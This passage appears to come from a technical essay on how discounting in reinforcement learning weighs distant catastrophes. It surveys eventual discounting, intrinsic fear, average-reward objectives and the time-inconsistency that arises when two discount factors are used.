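In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, action A always leads to success and then visits a good state every second step. Action B visits a good state at every step unless it fails permanently. If the chance of failure is 10% and γ is 0.99, A is worth about 50 and B is worth 90 under ordinary discounting, so the agent chooses B. Eventual discounting ignores the time between visits, which makes A worth 100 and B worth 90, so the agent chooses A. Voloshin and colleagues call choosing B "catastrophic myopic behavior" and show that it can occur with any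 fixed γ under ordinary discounting.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the same idea to safety. It trains a backup policy with an undiscounted penalty of 1 for a violation, so the expected penalty is the probability of ever violating the rule. The program replaces the main agent's action with the backup policy's whenever the estimated risk is too high. Splitting actions into smaller steps doesn't change the penalty for a violation, but neither does a real delay. A collision after ten time steps gets the same penalty as one after a million, even if the longer delay would let everyone leave the ship.

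Without discounting, updates are no longer guaranteed to shrink the errors. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual method for teaching robots to predict their worst future danger needs γ below 1 for stable learning but gives the right answer only as γ approaches 1. They use separate settings to keep learning stable and to control how far ahead the robot looks, which predicted danger more accurately on humanoid robots. However, the look-ahead averages 100 steps in their main configuration, so the experiments provide little evidence about dangers thousands of steps away.

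Recent work on safe reinforcement learning has no standard way to treat delay. Constrained methods still commonly discount safety costs, while work that aims for guarantees often uses undiscounted probabilities. The methods described here assume that each action lasts one step, so their designers didn't have to choose between discounting by number of decisions and discounting by elapsed time.

### Bringing the warning forward

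Another approach is to penalise the agent before a catastrophe happens. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) train a second network to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps (the fear radius). The program multiplies this estimate by a fixed factor and subtracts the result from the learning target. It also stores dangerous states separately, so the second network keeps training on them after the agent has learned to avoid them.

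They prove that this lowers the average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. With rewards between 0 and 1, a fear factor of 10 and a 0.1% chance of being in the zone, the average reward falls by at most 0.01 per step. On two simple tasks, the agents learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids, they had fewer catastrophes and earned more reward.

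The signal works only if the fear radius reaches back to a point where the agent can still avoid the catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues count the radius in the agent's steps. If an agent could choose how long its actions last, a radius of five steps would cover 100 time instances with 20-instance actions but only five with one-instance actions. Short actions could therefore delay the warning until it was too late, even if the reward were discounted by elapsed time. A designer can avoid this by measuring the radius in time instances.

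### Average reward

Without discounting, an agent can maximise its average reward per unit of time. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, extend this objective to actions that last several time steps. They divide the total reward by the number of time steps rather than the number of actions, so splitting a long action into shorter ones doesn't change the average.

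Averaging rewards works well for a catastrophe that keeps recurring. If a 100-point penalty occurs once every 10,000 instances, it lowers the average by 0.01 points per instance. Giving up 20 points each time to prevent it lowers the average by 0.002. The agent therefore prevents the catastrophe, although an agent that discounts rewards with γ = 0.999 would not.

Maximizing long-run average reward fails for a one-off catastrophe in a task that always ends, because every policy then has an average of zero, as Harutyunyan and colleagues noted for agents that stop at a goal. Any finite penalty, however large, averages out to zero over an endless future. Wan and colleagues note that decisions in states the agent visits only finitely often don't affect the average. They give this as a reason not to worry about inaccurate values in those states, but it would also apply to the one decision that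 could have prevented a final disaster.

The designer can partly fix this by making the loss of reward after a failure permanent. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) uses an average-reward calculation to find the states from which a controller can stay safe forever. If each safe time step earns 1 point and each step after a failure earns nothing, only a policy that is certain to stay safe can average 1. But if failure is certain, the average is zero no matter when it happens.

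### Two discount factors can reverse a plan

A seemingly simpler remedy is to give catastrophes their own discount factor, closer to 1 than the factor for ordinary rewards. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* does this for safety costs. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a single factor, though it notes that its method could use separate ones. If both factors apply per time instance, splitting an action doesn't change the weight of either catastrophes or rewards. But with two factors, the agent can make a plan and later abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened.

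Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 for ordinary rewards and 0.999 for catastrophes. At some future time step, the agent will be able to give up 50 points of ordinary reward to prevent a 100-point catastrophe 1,000 steps later.

| Instances until the choice | Cost of prevention | Catastrophe penalty | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.7 | 30.1 | Prevent |
| 100 | 18.3 | 33.3 | Prevent |
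| 50 | 30.3 | 35.0 | Prevent |
| 20 | 40.9 | 36.0 | Let it happen |
| 0 | 50.0 | 36.8 | Let it happen |

The agent plans to prevent the catastrophe until the choice is 34 instances away. After that, it gives the loss from prevention more weight than the penalty, so it lets the catastrophe happen. An evaluator who asked early on for the agent's plan would be misled about what it will do. With a single discount factor of 0.999, the loss would outweigh the penalty at every distance, so the agent's choice would still be bad but would be predictable.

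The reversal happens because the two weights shrink at different rates. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that an agent discounting a single stream of rewards sticks to its plans in every environment only if its later weights are proportional to those it used at the start. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, they must take the form γ^t. A sum such as 0.99^t + 0.999^t doesn't have this form, because it shrinks by about 0.55% in the first time step but by only about 0.1% per step much later.

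An inconsistent agent can break its plans repeatedly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that looks only two steps ahead and can collect a reward that grows slightly each time it waits. At every step it plans to wait once and then collect, so it waits forever and gets nothing. They also prove that small departures from consistency cause only small losses, so two nearly equal discount factors are less dangerous than the pair in the table. But nearly equal factors also do little to make distant catastrophes count for more than other distant events.

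Leaving the catastrophe undiscounted would fix the example, since 100 points always outweigh 50, but it wouldn't remove the problem in general. With an undiscounted penalty of 40 points, the agent would plan to prevent the catastrophe while the choice was at least 23 instances away, then plan not to once it was closer.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that such an agent has no single standard for comparing policies, because its earlier and later preferences disagree. One response is to have the agent anticipate its later choices and plan around them. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) develops a method for finding such policies. In the example, an agent that foresaw its refusal might take an earlier precaution that sacrificed less reward, if one existed.

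The other response is to fix all the weights at the start and keep them. Lattimore and Hutter show that any such schedule is consistent. The agent then has to track the time. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) train policies that depend on time in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, and their agents did better on Atari games than those of an earlier method that ignored it. In the example, an agent that started 100 instances before the choice would keep the weights of 18.3 and 33.3 and prevent the catastrophe. An identical agent that started at the moment of the choice would let it happen, so the designer would also have to decide when to start counting time.
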